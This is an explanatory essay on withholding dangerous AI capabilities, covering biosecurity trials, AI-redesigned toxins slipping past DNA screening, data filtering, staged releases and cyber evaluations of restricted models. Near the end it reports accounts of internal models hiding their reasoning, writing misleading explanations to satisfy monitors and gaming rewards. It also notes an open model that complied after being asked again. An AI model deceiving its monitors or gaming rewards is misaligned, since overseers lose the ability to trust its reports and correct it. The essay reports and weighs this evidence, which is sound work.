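Five of the 76 beginners in the internet group completed the core tasks in eight weeks with no teacher and no AI, so the need for tacit knowledge held back most of them but not all. An attacker would still have a harder time, because the study provided an equipped laboratory and the right materials and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one project.

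The models in the trial are now old. The trial began with systems such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5 arrived only two weeks before the end. The result therefore can't set an upper limit on how much current models help, particularly for people who have had more practice with them than the trial's four hours of training. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. It is still good evidence that, in 2025, models with high scores on written biology tests gave beginners little practical help.

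Most of the newer evidence concerns work done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on such tasks as novices with only the internet. It also mentions an analysis arguing that people exaggerate the barrier of tacit knowledge, and that the best models can now accurately guide a user through recovering a live human virus. Nobody appears to have tested that claim with beginners in a laboratory. Robots might also remove part of the barrier. In three laboratory tests, a liquid-handling machine assembled DNA using scripts written by an OpenAI model.

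AI developers' own tests don't fill the gap. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices used either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reviewers checked the plans for 14 things that a workable plan should contain, but nobody tried the plans out. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but admitted that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier.

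That conclusion is stronger than the trial supports. The comparison with Kimi K3 measures only the risk Beam adds beyond Kimi K3's, and the result could be the same if both models helped a great deal. The company says its laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

### Warning about toxic molecules

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues published a warning about AI in chemistry. Their model normally helped design drugs by avoiding toxic molecules. When they reversed that aim, the model listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours, both known and new, as Chan and colleagues recount. Urbina's team announced the result but withheld the details.

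The announcement revealed the central idea, which a person with a similar model could follow without the missing details. Withholding the list of candidate molecules still had some value, because an attacker without a suitable model had nothing to work from. The remaining protection was that anyone with such a list would still have to make and test the molecules to learn whether the predictions were right.

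### Repairing a gap before publishing it

Laboratories buy custom DNA from companies, which check each order against known dangerous sequences. In 2023, while preparing for a workshop with the biochemist David Baker, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft used AI to redesign the toxin ricin so that its genetic code looked different. They sent the sequences to four companies, and nearly all of them passed the checks, according to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at MIT. A White House biosecurity official who saw their paper at the workshop advised them not to circulate it.

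They treated the gap as a zero-day and borrowed their procedure from computer security. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how it worked:

1. The researchers told a small group at the workshop about the gap and kept it from the public.
2. For ten months they worked in confidence with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to measure the problem and write patches for the screening software.
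3. They waited until companies had widely adopted the patches before disclosing the gap publicly.
4. They asked government agencies and outside experts what to publish. Some wanted everything made public so that others could repeat and extend the work, while others wanted restraint.
5. They sorted their data and code by hazard, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.
6. *Science* published the paper in October 2025, and a nonprofit called the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) took charge of the sensitive material.
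7. Researchers who want that material must now give IBBIS their name, employer and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

Under the arrangement, IBBIS can release material when the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft's researchers set up an endowment to pay for the arrangement indefinitely.

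This provided an organisation willing to decide who gets the details, and the money to keep it running, both of which the H5N1 board had lacked. It also lets other scientists check the findings, which the botulinum researchers' secrecy had prevented. How well it does so will depend on the committee, because a sceptic whose request it refuses could not repeat the work in full.

The success also depended on the kind of flaw. The gap was in software that a fairly small number of companies used, so the researchers knew whom to tell and what a repair would involve. For a method of making a virus more contagious, the procedure could stall at the second step for years.

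Even this repair was incomplete. Chan and colleagues report that the revised methods detected the redesigned proteins substantially better, but further advances in AI will soon require stronger methods. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA, and DNA made this way doesn't go through the checks that companies run on orders.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

A developer can also withhold information from the AI model itself by removing it from the training data. This could be especially useful for an open-weight model, because the developer can't monitor what people do with it after release.

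Evo 2 is a model that learns patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text. Its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The model then did badly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. ESM3 designs proteins, and its developers removed viral proteins from its training data. Its performance on virus tasks dropped noticeably.

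These gaps can be refilled. After researchers trained Evo 2 further on 110 harmful human viruses, it better predicted sequences from other human viruses held back from that training. It also gained a modest ability to identify variants of the Covid virus that escape immunity. Chan and colleagues report that other testers got ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins from partial descriptions, even though its developers had filtered its training data. Developers have tried altering a model's weights to make this kind of retraining harder, but informed attackers still recovered some of the abilities.

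Filtering therefore makes a model harder to misuse, but how much harder depends on how easily someone can get the missing data. The barrier is fairly low for a person who can download the data and knows how to retrain a model. It would be higher if the data were hard to get, and some scientists now want to restrict access to it.

### Graded access to pathogen data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five levels by how much each type would help an AI model learn something dangerous.

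| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Confirmed identity |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the intended use |
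| 4 | How variants become more contagious, more harmful or better at escaping immunity than natural viruses | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, researchers would work inside a secure computing system. They would send their code to the data instead of downloading the data, and staff would check anything the researchers wanted to take out. The system would also stop them from exporting the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous material. Health researchers in England already use a similar system to study patients' records, though not to train large AI models.

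Bloomfield and colleagues have tried to learn from earlier systems that annoyed scientists. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to decide who may see genetic data about patients, and their refusals are difficult or impossible to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal would guarantee quick decisions and a neutral appeal. It would put a board independent of the NIH in charge, because the NIH funds much of the research. The rules would cover private companies as well as scientists with government grants.

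More than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework of this kind, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), while the White House wants to train AI on huge scientific datasets. Critics can point to Covid, when scientists everywhere needed data on a new human virus. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) asks how such rules would have worked in the first weeks of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That should help once officials have recognised the outbreak, but the scientists best placed to recognise it early might still be waiting for permission to see the data.

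The levels also depend on Bloomfield and colleagues' assumption that a model needs experimental data about how a virus behaves, not just its genetic sequence, to learn the most dangerous things. This assumption may prove wrong. They note that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will thrive. If future models can predict the traits that matter most in the same way, the lower levels will need stricter controls, and many more scientists will have to ask for access.

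The proposal's main limit is that it covers only new data. The viral sequences that restored some of Evo 2's missing abilities already existed, so these rules would not have kept them from anyone. The rules could be more effective at restricting data from future experiments that measure how particular mutations change a virus, which are expensive and which few laboratories can perform.

Another proposal is to control access to the AI tools themselves. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) suggests matching the checks on users to the risk of each tool. Many tools are already too widely available for such checks to work. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. The survey found no link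 between how useful a tool was for causing harm and how hard it was to get, so most developers had probably never considered the potential for harm when deciding how available to make their tools.

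## How long withholding an AI model works

A developer that restricts a model usually expects other developers to build something similar before long, so the value of the restriction depends mostly on what people can do in the meantime. OpenAI restricted a language model in 2019, and Anthropic restricted a much more capable one in 2026. What happened afterwards gives a rough idea of how much time each company gained.

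### GPT-2, released in four steps

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text in convincing English. The company worried that people would misuse the model, for example to write fake news or spam in bulk, so it published only the smallest of four versions at first and released the three larger ones over the next nine months.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
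|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, explains that the gaps between versions left time to study the risks and benefits. OpenAI let four research institutions examine the full version before releasing it to the public. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the text, which produced the scores in the table. Going from 355 to 774 million parameters raised the score by 0.65, but going from there to the full version raised it by only 0.19. OpenAI said this small difference, measured during the delay, made it more inclined to release the full model.

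Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the text written by the full model, but the company thought the detector too unreliable to use alone. Even so, when OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords), but had found no cases of either.

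That is fairly weak evidence about the full model, because the public had used only the smaller versions. Successful misuse might also have gone unnoticed, since nobody had a reliable way to recognise text the models had written. But the 774-million-parameter version had been available for more than two months, and its writing was nearly as convincing as the full model's.

OpenAI couldn't have kept the full version of GPT-2 to itself for much longer. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some of them, including Hugging Face, had also chosen to release their own models in stages. Later that month, two master's students released their own version of the full-size model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. The public therefore went without a model of that size for about six months, rather than the nine months that OpenAI withheld its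 own.

Many AI researchers objected to the delay. They expected each other to publish the software along with the paper, which let others check that a model worked as its makers claimed, according to Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a dissertation based on 42 interviews with people in the field. Shevlane also argues that staged release depends on coordination. OpenAI could decide when to release its own model, but it couldn't stop a student from building another.

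The harm OpenAI feared didn't appear, so the six-month delay probably prevented very little. It also did little damage, because researchers could study the smaller versions. People still cite GPT-2 as proof that companies exaggerate the danger of their models for publicity. It is reasonable to remember the episode when a company calls its model dangerous, but it isn't evidence about whether the next model is dangerous.

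### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview seven years later. News of the model leaked before the company announced it on 7 April 2026, so Anthropic did not control when people learned it existed.

Anthropic gave model access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It published a long system card describing the model's dangers but said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

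The company's main reason was that defenders needed time. It expected other developers to produce equally capable models soon, and some of those developers might be less careful. It also said it needed better safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous answers, and planned to try them first on a less capable model. Its eventual goal was to let everyone safely use models this capable. It promised the selected organisations up to $100 million worth of free use.

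The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the shorter kind, a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks of this kind, which no model could complete before April 2025.

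The longer test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

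The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The model also started with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once it had access to their networks, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

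Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. But about a month later, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version had completed it in three of ten attempts and "The Last Ones" in six of ten. Anthropic was restricting a model that was still improving, so the public description of its abilities was soon out of date.

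### What smaller models could already do

Restricting Mythos Preview would have achieved little if attackers could have done the same things with models that were already public. Stanislav Fort made this kind of argument in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* within days of the announcement. He works for AISLE, which has its own AI system for finding software flaws.

Fort took two flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate its model, cut out the relevant pieces of code and gave them to eight smaller and cheaper models. All eight found the first flaw, which was in the operating system FreeBSD. The second flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was subtler and had gone unnoticed for 27 years. One model explained it completely and another came close, but a third classified the code as sound. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported that a second study had also reproduced many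 of Anthropic's examples with small, freely available models.

Fort's models had a large advantage because he showed them where to look. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview a whole project and asked it to find a flaw, whereas Fort gave his models one short passage of code, some background and, for the OpenBSD flaw, a hint about the kind of mistake. He says his tests don't show that these models could find and exploit such flaws by themselves. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, later gave several leading public models the complete files without the hints, and none correctly identified either flaw.

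A reader then showed one of Fort's models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort tested six models three times each on both versions of the code. All six found the real flaw every time, but only one recognised every time that the repaired code was safe, and three got this wrong every time.

False alarms matter because nearly all code is free of serious flaws. Suppose a program has 10,000 parts, of which ten are flawed. A model that catches all ten but wrongly flags half of the others will produce 5,005 warnings, of which about one in 500 will be real. An expert would have to check the warnings by hand or build a system to filter them. AISLE has built such a system, and Fort argues that this expertise matters more than the choice of model.

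Anthropic's own evidence had the same gap. In April, Schneier and Lie's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* compared Anthropic's examples to a "highlight reel" and pointed out that outsiders could not tell how often the model had wrongly flagged good code. The company's public list of findings has since filled part of the gap.

The evidence that Mythos Preview differed from other models is stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws. ExploitBench, a test developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and measures how far it can turn each one into a working attack. Mythos Preview reached the most serious level, full control, on 16 to 18 of them. GPT-5.5, a public OpenAI model that did about as well on many other hacking tests, reached it on only one or two.

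Fort accepts part of this. His smaller models could discuss how to attack FreeBSD, but none produced the method that Mythos Preview had used. He adds that defenders seldom need a complete exploit, because they mostly have to find flaws, judge how serious they are and fix them. If he is right, this is a good argument for the restriction, because the ability that was hardest to get elsewhere was also one that attackers needed more than defenders did.

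Some people suspected that Anthropic wanted publicity. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, had it scanned with Mythos Preview and learned of just one minor flaw. He called the affair a very successful marketing stunt. But cURL is one of the most thoroughly checked programs, and Mozilla's experience with Firefox was quite different. Still, a company that says its product is too dangerous to sell does advertise its power, and Anthropic planned to charge the selected organisations once their free use ran out.

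AISLE has a commercial interest too, because it benefits if customers think a good system can make up for a weaker model. In a later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort reported that his company found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it. This is good evidence that specialists didn't need Mythos Preview, but it doesn't show what an ordinary criminal could have done with a cheap model. AISI's results deserve more weight than either company's claims because AISI sells neither models nor scanning tools.

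### From fifty organisations to wider access

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, about two months after announcing Mythos Preview. Fable 5 offered most of a Mythos model's abilities but blocked dual-use cyber work. This denied attackers some help, but it also meant refusing requests that a hospital's security staff might have good reason to make.

In August, Anthropic began giving defenders some of that help without giving them the model. Customers could use the Claude Security service to have Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scan their own code. They would get a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but couldn't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic reasoned that most of the danger comes from letting people talk to the model directly, because they can then try to steer it towards something harmful.

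Giving customers a list of flaws in the code they submit is a useful compromise, but the list would also help an attacker who submitted somebody else's code. That could be open-source software, which anyone can download, or private code stolen from a company. The arrangement therefore depends on Anthropic checking who its customers are and what they are scanning.

By 6 October, Anthropic had created three tiers of access for security professionals, who can apply for the one that suits their work. Every tier includes the company's most capable models and blocks fewer cyber requests than public access does. The original organisations moved into a tier named Specialized Access. In six months, the company had gone from admitting about 50 organisations to letting any qualified security team apply.

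When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, it prepared a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests and gave selected users more access through a programme named Daybreak. The public could therefore use the model for other work from the start. But anyone who gets around the refusals can use abilities that OpenAI meant to withhold. Mythos Preview didn't have this weakness, because outsiders couldn't send it requests.

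In November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a model made for security work, and offered it to selected customers in Daybreak Red, the part of the programme for people who test defences by attacking them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* describes extra identity checks and more frequent reports to OpenAI when a request involves high-risk behaviour. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber does better than Astra at most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. Keeping the two models separate makes control simpler because OpenAI can improve its best hacking model without making it public.

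### Estimating how much time a restriction gains

A restriction on one company's model stops protecting people when attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. There are two ways to estimate how soon that happens.

The shorter estimate is the time until another company releases a comparable model to the public. For Mythos Preview, this took only weeks by some measures. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* covers an AISI comparison in which GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on hacking tests. By July, four publicly released closed models had finished "The Last Ones". Developers of closed models keep the weights, so attackers still have to get past the safeguards.

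AISI and its American counterpart turn off the safeguards when they test closed models, to learn the most a model can do. Ordinary users can't turn them off, so a public successor is a rather poor substitute for the original. GPT-5.5 was also far behind the original on ExploitBench. Withholding the original therefore probably gains more than a few weeks.

The longer estimate is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones in overall ability since January. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

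AISI found this range by looking for an older closed model that matched each new open one. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June. On short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated attacks, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

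If open-weight models took four to seven months from 7 April to match Mythos Preview, they would do so between early August and early November. AISI warned against using its figures this way because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump that open models might take longer to match.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and was due to release its weights on 27 July. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the model with AISI. The table below combines the two bodies' results on "The Last Ones".

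| Model | Released or announced | Open weights? | Average steps, out of 32 | Finished, out of 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | No | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | No | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Yes | 11 | none reported |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Yes | 17 | 1 |
| Best closed models by July | various | No | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

Kimi K3 completed about as many steps on average as Claude Opus 4.6, which put it five months behind. It finished the attack once and Mythos Preview had finished it three times, but chance could easily explain that difference. A model with a 30% success rate has about a 15% chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts.

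ExploitBench separated the models much more clearly. Kimi K3 did not reach full control on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. So in July, anyone could download a model that could sometimes take over a weakly defended network but couldn't do the hardest part of writing an exploit.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in mid-August. It released the model in stages, starting with trusted partners only, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). By about early September, anyone could download the weights. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, thinks GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he also mentions that Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in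 Firefox.

Irregular, a company that tests AI security, was somewhat less impressed. In its tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complicated attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but the leading models were ahead. Lambert could be right as well, because the leading models had improved since April.

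If he is right, Anthropic's restriction gave defenders about five months before attackers could download a similar model. They had slightly longer than that, since some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. The time might have been much shorter if another closed model with weak safeguards had matched Mythos Preview. It might also be shorter for the next restricted model if open models keep getting closer to the best closed ones.

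### Whether defenders used the time

Five months helps only if someone uses the time to fix flaws. The best available evidence is a study described in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which compared 13 large American firms that had access to Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese technology firms that couldn't get it. The 13 firms went on to disclose about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month on top of 29. Their own security teams went from finding about four a month to 32.

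Anthropic chose the 13 firms, and they may have been about to improve anyway. Measured against 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40%. These 26 firms are probably more like the 13 than the Chinese firms are, so 40% is the safer figure, though it could be too low if the 26 were also using good AI tools. Both figures measure increases in the flaws that firms disclosed, not in the flaws that they repaired or that attackers would have used.

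The study also found that independent researchers who had been paid to look for flaws in the 13 firms' software moved on to other companies' products. Firms that never had access to the model may therefore have benefited too.

Repair was much slower than discovery, especially for open-source software, where maintainers had dealt with only about an eighth of Anthropic's reports by November. Suppose that defenders repair a share *r* of the remaining dangerous flaws each month. After *t* months, they will have removed

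1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*

of the flaws they started with. If *r* is 10%, five months removes about 41% of them. If *r* is 2%, five months removes less than 10%, and even a whole year removes only about 22%. A developer that wants a restriction to do more good may therefore achieve more by paying for repairs than by extending it. OpenAI seems to have taken this route with its own models. The Vanguard USA cites a report that the company spent $1.2 million on scanning the core of the Linux operating system and preparing patches for 948 possible flaws, or about $1,270 for each.

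The time also helped some defenders much more than others. Schneier and Lie pointed out that language models tend to do best on the kind of code they learned from, such as popular browsers and open-source projects. They may do worse on the software in medical devices, factories and small banks. An attacker who knows one of those fields well could supply the missing knowledge and use the model to find flaws in its software. The roughly 50 organisations with access, most of them large, couldn't cover all of this software, so Schneier and Lie wanted specialists in these fields to have access too.

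In October, companies disclosed so many critical flaws in popular software that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert mentions serious flaws affecting GitLab, a service for storing code, and the programming language PHP. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were struggling to keep up. This suggests that much work remained after the five months. It doesn't prove that attackers had gained the advantage, because defenders also find and disclose more flaws when they look harder.

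### Why open weights are a separate decision

Anthropic and OpenAI widened access to their models, and they could have narrowed it again if something had gone wrong. Publishing the weights would have removed that option, so even a developer that is happy to let the public use a model may have good reasons to keep its weights private.

Once a model's weights are public, the main remaining safeguard is its training to refuse harmful requests. In AISI's tests, the open models' refusals were rarely an obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some tasks but complied after being asked again a few times.

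Open weights also have benefits that a restricted service can't fully match. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending private data to anyone, and no company can later take the model away. Researchers can study the model's internal workings, as AISI does in some of its own safety research. Open models are also cheap. At advertised prices, a full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help both criminals and the volunteers who maintain software.

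Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 for judging open models by their marginal risk. This was a good reply to people who treated every open model as a new threat, because that year's models probably gave competent hackers little they didn't already have.

The same reasoning can now count against a release. Suppose that 20 criminal groups can already write advanced exploits, and that the first open-weight model able to do so adds another 80. A second, similar model might add only two. Judged by marginal risk, most of the danger therefore comes from the first release, and developers can fairly release similar models afterwards. This also gives every developer a reason to claim that someone else has already released an equally capable model. Independent tests such as AISI's can help check that claim.

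Assessments of how much risk an open model adds should give only partial weight to a closed model with the same ability. If the closed model's safeguards stop most criminals, an open model without them still adds a lot of risk, however many people pay for the closed one.

The current argument is about whether the feared harm has arrived. In early October, Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little public sign of trouble. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He expected more attacks but no collapse. He was responding to people such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said it would be a disaster if criminals got hold of the model.

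By the end of the month, after the wave of disclosures, Lambert largely stood by this but said he was nervous about it. He thought "fine" might be the wrong word for anyone who hadn't expected a difficult period. He also noted that an attacker needs more than an exploit. For example, someone with a Firefox exploit that works through a web page still has to get people to visit the page.

His evidence is hard to interpret because a quiet September could mean either that the danger had been exaggerated or that the restriction had worked. Defenders had five months to repair software before GLM-5.3 became available, but they would have had no such time if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing software that the selected organisations had scanned with similar software that nobody had scanned. If attackers using open models did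 far more damage to the second group, the restriction probably helped.

Open models have caught up with many of the publicly available closed models. In a November comparison described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, the security company A Security hid flaws in specially built web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in each run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, at least as many as any of the five commercial models. But the test did not include the most restricted models, and A Security used its own system to run the attacks.

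A restriction on a closed model becomes harder to justify as open models catch up. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defenders, leave them worse off than attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. Their complaint is fair for tasks that open models already do well, because the limits hold back law-abiding users while doing little to stop attackers.

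Restrictions still offer some protection on harder tasks. The testing company Vals had models attack two simulated companies, according to Mediafax. A restricted version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol met about 81% of the goals overall, and DeepSeek's open model met 73%. When the attacker had to break into one company to reach another, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's met 21. A developer could use such results to lift its restrictions one ability at a time, starting with those that open models already have.

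## Who decides what is withheld, and who can check

Withholding a model can be good for business. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its first list of partners included only one bank, JPMorganChase. *Release tension* (2026) reports that within days, the directors of a bank in Asia had summoned their chief executive to ask how the bank could get access.

AI companies may also gain when governments worry about their competitors. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned US policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that companies selling closed models stand to benefit if open ones face more scrutiny. The warnings may be right, but a company that profits from a warning shouldn't be the only one to judge whether it is.

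### Schneier and Lie's objection

Schneier and David Lie began their April 2026 essay on Mythos Preview by praising Anthropic for holding the model back. They wrote that this was the kind of responsible disclosure security researchers had long urged, and that it was evidence of the company's seriousness. They also thought it sensible to start with the makers of the most widely used software, so that they could repair it before attackers caught up.

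Schneier and Lie objected to Anthropic deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. The company had limited staff, money and expertise. If it missed a flaw in the software that runs a hospital, the patients would suffer from a decision in which they had no say. Schneier and Lie didn't think a democratic society should leave such a choice to a for-profit company, however well it behaved.

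They also complained that Anthropic had published its successes without the figures needed to judge them. Suppose a company announces that its model has found 20 spectacular flaws, and an expert needs an hour to check each report the model produces. Checking would take 25 hours if the model produced 25 reports, but more than twelve years of full-time work for one person if it produced 25,000. The total number of reports would barely help an attacker, so a company can't plausibly cite safety as a reason for leaving it out.

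Schneier and Lie proposed three remedies that didn't require releasing the model to everyone: independent audits coordinated between countries, a legal duty to publish aggregate performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. A reader named Steve replied that professors would share the model with their graduate students, and that the essay ignored the risks of wider access. That is a fair objection to funded access, but it doesn't affect the other two remedies.

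Another reader, BCS, suggested borrowing from the rules on truth in advertising. A company that published a flattering selection of facts would be partly responsible for any harm that followed from the false impression this created. It would have good reason either to publish all the facts or to mark clearly what it had cut.

Anthropic's main answer was that there was little time. Logan Graham of Anthropic said that other companies would release models with similar powers within six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). He said the company needed to talk about the model publicly so the security industry could understand what might be coming. Waiting for governments to agree on an audit system could easily take that long.

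This is a good argument for acting first and consulting later, but a poor one for omitting the error rate. Anthropic has since partly addressed the objection by publishing running totals of the flaws its models report and letting many more security teams apply for access, though it still decides who qualifies.

Giving the decision to a government doesn't solve the problem of who can check it. When OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that a small group of partners would get it first. The Information described this as a new normal after the Trump administration's showdown with Anthropic. Investors and executives quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) wanted the government to set rules instead of deciding case by case. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI company, warned that developers could game any benchmarks the rules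 relied on. That risk is worth taking, because officials who decide in private who gets access are no easier to check than a company that does the same.

### Models that stay inside the company

Outsiders can at least try out a released model, but they learn about an internal one only from the developer, people the developer gives access to, or leaks.

In August 2026 Anthropic voluntarily disclosed an internal model it called "Model 2". Its staff used the model heavily to write code, run agents and generate data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company found the model noticeably better than earlier ones at many internal tasks, but had no plans to release it.

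The same risk report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". The company also said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability. Disclosing this was useful and didn't help attackers. But outsiders couldn't test the model themselves, so they had to rely on Anthropic's judgement at a time when Anthropic had less confidence in its own tests.

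The November 2026 Axios report on unreleased models also drew on information from inside the companies, but through unofficial channels. Its sources were more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. They described internal models that hid how they had reached an answer or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that staff found the models hard or even impossible to control in some tests.

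Part of the trouble came from reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for passing tests. Daily Sabah explains that an advanced system can learn to earn the rewards without doing what the tests were meant to encourage. Some people who spoke to Axios thought their companies could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

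Anonymous accounts like these are hard to weigh. Worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so two dozen sources are weak evidence of what most of the staff believe. Readers also can't check which models the sources meant or how often the behaviour occurred. A company could settle much of this by publishing how often its monitors caught misleading explanations, without revealing how the monitors work.

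Neither company's published reply gave such figures. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Business Today reported that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security.

Anthropic's remark matters because a developer may give an internal model access to its own code and computers and run it with weaker safeguards than a public model has. OpenAI did this in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Keeping such a model internal prevents criminals from using it but also excludes most of the people who might notice it misbehaving. The company still benefits from the model's work, so it has less reason to fix the problem than if it couldn't use the model until it was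 safe.

### Two break-ins and when people heard of them

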